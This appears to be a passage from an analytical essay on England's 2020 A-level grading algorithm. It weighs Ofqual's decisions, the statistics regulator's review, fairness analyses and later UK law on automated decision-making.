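He asked the MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. All of them could reasonably call themselves A-grade students, but in a normal year 200 would get a B in the exam. To keep national results steady, Ofqual had to give about 200 of them a B without an exam.

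The committee's chair cut Taylor off there, but the arithmetic supports him. If nothing distinguishes the students, 160 of the 200 who receive a B would have got an A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 who receive an A would have got a B. That makes 320 wrong grades, compared with 200 if everyone were given an A. In this example, holding the distribution steady makes individual grades less accurate, even if the statistics behind it are perfect. A good rank order helps when students differ in strength, but teachers can't predict who will have a bad day in the exam.

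Jones and Safak had made a similar point in August when they called the choice of goal political. Taylor, who resigned at the end of 2020, later put it more bluntly. Taylor (2021) argues in *Is the algorithm working for us?*, an essay for a think tank, that the algorithm was unbiased and did what Ofqual asked, but that the request was unfair. In the press release for the essay, the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm* (2021), Taylor says, "It was the human decision making that failed."

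Taylor and the Institute disagree about what should have happened instead. The Institute wanted the public to debate the goal in advance. In the Schools Week interview *Roger Taylor*, he called the task "an unsolvable problem", because no model could be accurate, prevent grade inflation and satisfy the public at once. He would have let grades rise and created more university places. But the interviewer pointed out that schools were already warning that students with top grades had no offers, because universities had taken too many people the year before.

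Taylor also had some evidence that asking the public would not have helped. In Ofqual's consultation, 54% of respondents agreed with its proposal on how much weight to give a school's past results, and 33% disagreed. But Sherwood objects in *An A\*, in Reputation Management?* that respondents did not know what the model would do to grades. Sherwood had also supported the idea at first, assuming that exam boards would use an algorithm to spot unusual results and then talk to the school.

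Better-informed debate was possible before results day. On 21 July, Ofqual presented limited information about the model at an online event. Huy Duong, the parent who had wanted Ofqual to spell out the trade-off for ministers, used data from one slide to estimate that nearly 40% of A-level grades would go down. The Guardian reported the estimate on 7 August, and the true figure was 39.1%. Ofqual could have published a similar estimate without releasing the formula.

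Sherwood also disputes Taylor's account of who chose the algorithm. In the essay, Taylor writes that Ofqual recommended either socially distanced exams or leaving certificates that would not count as A-levels, and that the government rejected both. In its options paper of 16 March 2020, Ofqual considered 11 possibilities and shortlisted three, including statistically adjusting teachers' estimates to match previous years' results. The leaving certificate was among the eight it dropped. Taylor's evidence to MPs had been closer to this paper, since he described calculated grades as Ofqual's third choice, after distanced exams and delayed exams.

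Ofqual could also have refused the minister's direction. Taylor told the committee that it may decline a direction that contradicts its legal duties, one of which is to award grades that command public confidence. But he thought it would have been improper to refuse merely because Ofqual doubted that the public would trust the grades. The duty seems to have little purpose if Ofqual cannot act on that doubt.

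Taylor's better defence is that the plan had looked fairer in the spring, when Ofqual expected disappointed students to sit an exam in the autumn and start university in January. By July, schools had not reopened and universities had made no arrangements for late entry, so students no longer had a realistic alternative to the calculated grade. July would have been a good time for Ofqual to go back to ministers, and it was also when the education committee asked Ofqual to publish the model.

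### The statistics regulator's review

The Royal Statistical Society asked for an independent review, as it recalls in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which regulates official statistics in the UK, published the review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, in March 2021. The Office looked at the grading models of all four UK nations and deliberately did not judge whether any exam regulator had performed well or badly.

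Much of the review supports Jones and Safak. The exam regulators did not publish their full methods in advance or fully explain how uncertain a predicted grade was. They took advice from education specialists but showed the methods to too few outside experts. Hardly anyone checked individual results before release, although the Office thought objections to grades far from a teacher's estimate were predictable. It also found that regulators who tested public opinion had asked mainly about how grades would be calculated, and much less about how the process would affect individuals. This may explain why Ofqual won majority support in its consultation but still faced protests.

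The Office is kinder on other points. It says the exam regulators' teams acted with "honesty and integrity", and it repeatedly allows for their lack of time. It also accepts that they had reasons for withholding details, such as not wanting to make students anxious or influence teachers' grades.

Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research, told MPs that only one of the ten members of its external advisory group worked for an organisation associated with the exam boards. The others came from organisations including the University of Oxford and UCAS, the university admissions service, and one belonged to the Royal Statistical Society's education policy group. The Society had complained about government employees and current or former staff of the exam regulators, so Meadows's figure does not fully address its complaint. The group was probably less closed than Jones and Safak suggest, but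 it was still small.

The Office feared that public bodies would now avoid useful models, and quoted Williamson's promise in January 2021 to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" that year. The Institute was more concerned about public bodies using algorithms without being accountable for them. But the Office also tells ministers that a model may be the wrong tool, and that they should ask whether people would accept its results even if those results were "right". This advice is closer than Kind's four conditions to Cori Crider's question of whether an algorithm should decide at all.

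A shorter summary, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, counts 40 lessons for people who build models, under three principles:

- **Be open and trustworthy.** Explain the model's aims and limitations, and act on feedback.
- **Be rigorous and ensure quality throughout.** Make clear who is accountable, involve a full range of experts and check the results.
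- **Meet the need and provide public value.** Consider whether a model is the right approach, test it with everyone it affects and settle the grounds and timing of appeals.

The Office for Statistics Regulation built these lessons, which by then numbered 41, into its 2022 guidance on models. It had first tested them on QCovid, a model for predicting who should be added to the list of people advised to shield from Covid-19, and reported that they worked well. QCovid was an easier case, because adding one person to the list did not mean removing another.

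The Office recommended a clear division between the person who commissions a model, usually a minister, and the officials who build it. Jones and Safak barely discussed this issue. The dispute over mock-exam appeals shows why the division matters. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual published its criteria for these appeals at about 3pm on 15 August, after agreeing them with Williamson's office. Williamson phoned that evening to say the criteria did not match government policy, and Ofqual's board met at around 10pm and took them down. Students could not have found out that weekend who was responsible for the appeals policy.

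The Office found it striking that all four nations' models had failed to win public confidence despite their differences. All four relied heavily on schools' past results, so their failure could mean that the public will not accept any predicted grade, or only that it will not accept one based on other people's results. Only the first explanation would support Taylor's written statement, reported in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, that a "better" algorithm would not have been much more acceptable.

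### How the model could be unbiased and still unfair

The Office described the disadvantage to poorer students as a perception, because the exam regulators' analyses had found no widening of the gaps between groups. Ofqual published its fullest analysis after the grades had been withdrawn. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini compared the teachers' grades, calculated grades and final grades of 2020 with exam results from 2018 and 2019. Their main A-level data for 2020 covered about 471,000 entries in 30 subjects at 2,547 schools and colleges.

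They first compared average results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and the deprivation of the student's neighbourhood. They then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the other characteristics and the student's GCSE results constant. They found no evidence that either the calculated or the final grades had systematically disadvantaged any of these groups. The calculated grades stayed closest to the pattern of earlier years.

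The data lacked information on social background for about 40% of A-level entries from colleges and private schools. The test also uses the inequalities of 2018 and 2019 as its standard, so a model that reproduced them exactly would pass. Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that the aim was to give students the grades they would have got in exams. That seems fair for judging the model alone.

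MPs had seen figures that appeared to show the opposite. The committee's chair said that at grade C and above, the model had reduced teachers' grades by 10.4% for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.3% for those from higher ones. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* reports that at A and A*, better-off students had the larger reductions.

A larger reduction is a sign of bias only if the teachers' grades were right. The research that Lee and colleagues review suggests that teachers tend to over-predict disadvantaged students' grades, but less so for those with high attainment. That would produce the pattern Ofqual found. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, which announced further research in 2021, also concluded that students from poorer families had been treated fairly.

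None of this refutes the Institute's claim that the model harmed strong students at schools with weak records. The analysis does not examine those students as a group or list a school's past results among its background variables. Family wealth does not reliably indicate a school's results, since many poor students go to successful schools and some well-off students go to weak ones.

There were also too few of these students to affect an average. The MP David Johnston told Taylor that Ofqual had put the number at about 0.2% of young people, and Taylor did not dispute it. If 0.2% of a group each lost two grades, the group's average would fall by 0.004 of a grade. That fall would be too small to notice in a comparison with earlier years, but each student who dropped two grades could lose a university place.

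*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophy paper named after the protesters' chant, helps to explain the disagreement. Catherine Stinson argues that bias can enter when people choose the problem, design the algorithm, build the model or use it, contrary to the common view that it comes only from the data. Stinson thinks the exam data were reasonably good, but that the model tied each student too closely to the school's record. More generally, Stinson warns that designing for the best average accuracy may serve most people well but unusual people badly.

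Stinson relies on an older definition, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, under which a system is unfair if it denies an opportunity to "an individual or group" on unreasonable grounds. Ofqual tested for unfairness to groups, but comparing group averages could not resolve an individual's complaint, such as that of the top student in the chemistry class described earlier.

The paper is less reliable on the facts. Stinson writes that grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods, but doesn't make clear what the grades are being compared with. Hardly any grades were higher than teachers' judgements. Top grades did rise from 2019, but they rose at comprehensives too, though by less than at private schools.

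Taylor told MPs that the problem of talented students at weak schools had "absorbed a lot of our time", contrary to Stinson's further assumption that the designers never considered it. Ofqual had looked for schools whose grades were mostly not inflated but which had one student far ahead of the rest. It concluded that a person would have to judge each case, and its lawyers advised that adding extra rules to the model would be arbitrary. Ofqual therefore planned for exam boards to contact these students on results day and tell them they probably had a good case for appeal. Taylor said Ofqual's guidance on appeals had by then become broad enough to allow this.

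This makes the case against Ofqual more serious. Stinson follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls it negligent to miss a risk one should have seen and reckless to knowingly create an unreasonable risk. Ofqual knew about the risk. Whether it was reckless depends on how good the planned appeals would have been, and Jones and Safak object that universities were already filling their places on results day.

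### How the Institute has used the case since

In August 2020 the Open Data Institute predicted that the grades would become a standard example in data ethics, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has used them that way. Its *Public sector use of data and algorithms*, which describes a research programme, uses the grading model as the example of a public algorithm that lacked accountability and transparency, including about "whether and why" to use it.

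Through the programme, the Institute is trying to find out which remedies work. It worked with AI Now, an American research institute, and the Open Government Partnership, an international body of governments and civil society groups, to survey the first wave of policies for algorithmic accountability in the public sector. It also studied one London council's use of predictive analytics. This is a sensible response to the A-level case, which shows what can go wrong but not whether any particular safeguard would have prevented it.

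*A learning curve?* (Samson and Pothong, 2025), the Institute's report with the Nuffield Foundation on AI in schools, uses the 2020 grades to show that even a simple algorithm can harm students. It repeats the Institute's earlier criticism about strong students at weak schools but describes the model differently.

Samson and Pothong write that the algorithm was not "highly complex (from a technical perspective) or opaque", because Ofqual had held a public consultation, and they cite Jones and Safak in support. Jones and Safak did say that the model was not advanced, but they also criticised Ofqual for withholding the model's details until results day. The consultation had not included those details. Samson and Pothong may mean only that people could follow the formula once they had it, which is true, but it was opaque to students waiting for their grades in July.

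Samson and Pothong also say that the model used "the ranking of the school". It used each school's past results, but the only rankings were teachers' rankings of their own students. The mistake leaves out the teachers' role in the process, which was the main way their bias could have affected a calculated grade.

Samson and Pothong's conclusions for schools are sounder. They want evidence that AI works, a clear explanation of the model and a way to challenge the outcome before anyone uses it in a way that could harm students' results. The exam authorities have also become cautious. Samson and Pothong report that AQA has warned against AI marking in high-stakes exams, and that Ofqual sees a possible role for AI in checking human markers but is concerned about bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency.

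### Which lessons became rules

The lesson about openness came closest to becoming a formal system. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing details of the algorithms they use in decisions. According to Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, the government created it in 2022 with six published records. Take-up was slow, and in January 2025 Samson and Pothong still found few entries, covering only some uses of AI.

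The standard would have helped in 2020 only if Ofqual had published its record before results day. By 13 August, Ofqual's technical report contained far more detail than most students could use.

The law on automated decisions has moved away from what critics of the grades wanted. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. The law firm Freshfields, in *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025), describes the change as an opportunity for businesses to use more automated decision-making. The general restriction on significant automated decisions now covers only those that use certain sensitive kinds of data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must still provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result and have a person review it.

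techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supported this. Its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) presents the new rules as based on risk and emphasises the benefits of automated decisions for the wider economy. There is a reasonable case for that approach, since restricting every significant automated decision would include some that people would welcome. But the type of data is a poor measure of risk. Exam results are not legally classed as sensitive data, yet they can determine whether someone goes to university.

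*For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, published in Civil Service World, makes the opposing case. It accepts that the old rule was weak, because the person overseeing a system may lack the time or knowledge to review its decisions properly, but argues that the bill narrowed the rule without fixing this. The Ada Lovelace Institute shared the concern about automated decisions and put them first in its *Policy briefing* for MPs in March 2025. A legal analysis it had commissioned found that people usually receive too little information about such decisions to challenge them. If so, a right to contest a decision may be of little use in practice.

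Campaigners used the A-level grades in this argument. Open Rights Group (2024) recalled the "debacle" in a December open letter about the bill and asked the government to ensure that machines alone would not make life-changing decisions. The case is mixed evidence for keeping the old law. Article 22 did not stop Ofqual from issuing the grades, and no court ruled on whether it applied. The government gave way within five days, under pressure from protests as well as threatened legal challenges.

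The new law would probably have made those challenges harder. Lee and colleagues confirm that the model used no information about students' protected characteristics or social background, so the remaining restriction would not have applied. Students would have had to rely on the safeguards, and Ofqual could again have argued that people were involved in the decision.

That argument would now depend on whether the human involvement was "meaningful". *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that ministers may define the term in secondary legislation, and that the ICO planned to publish updated guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026. The important question for a case like the A-level grades is whether reviewing a whole school's results counts as meaningful involvement in one student's grade.
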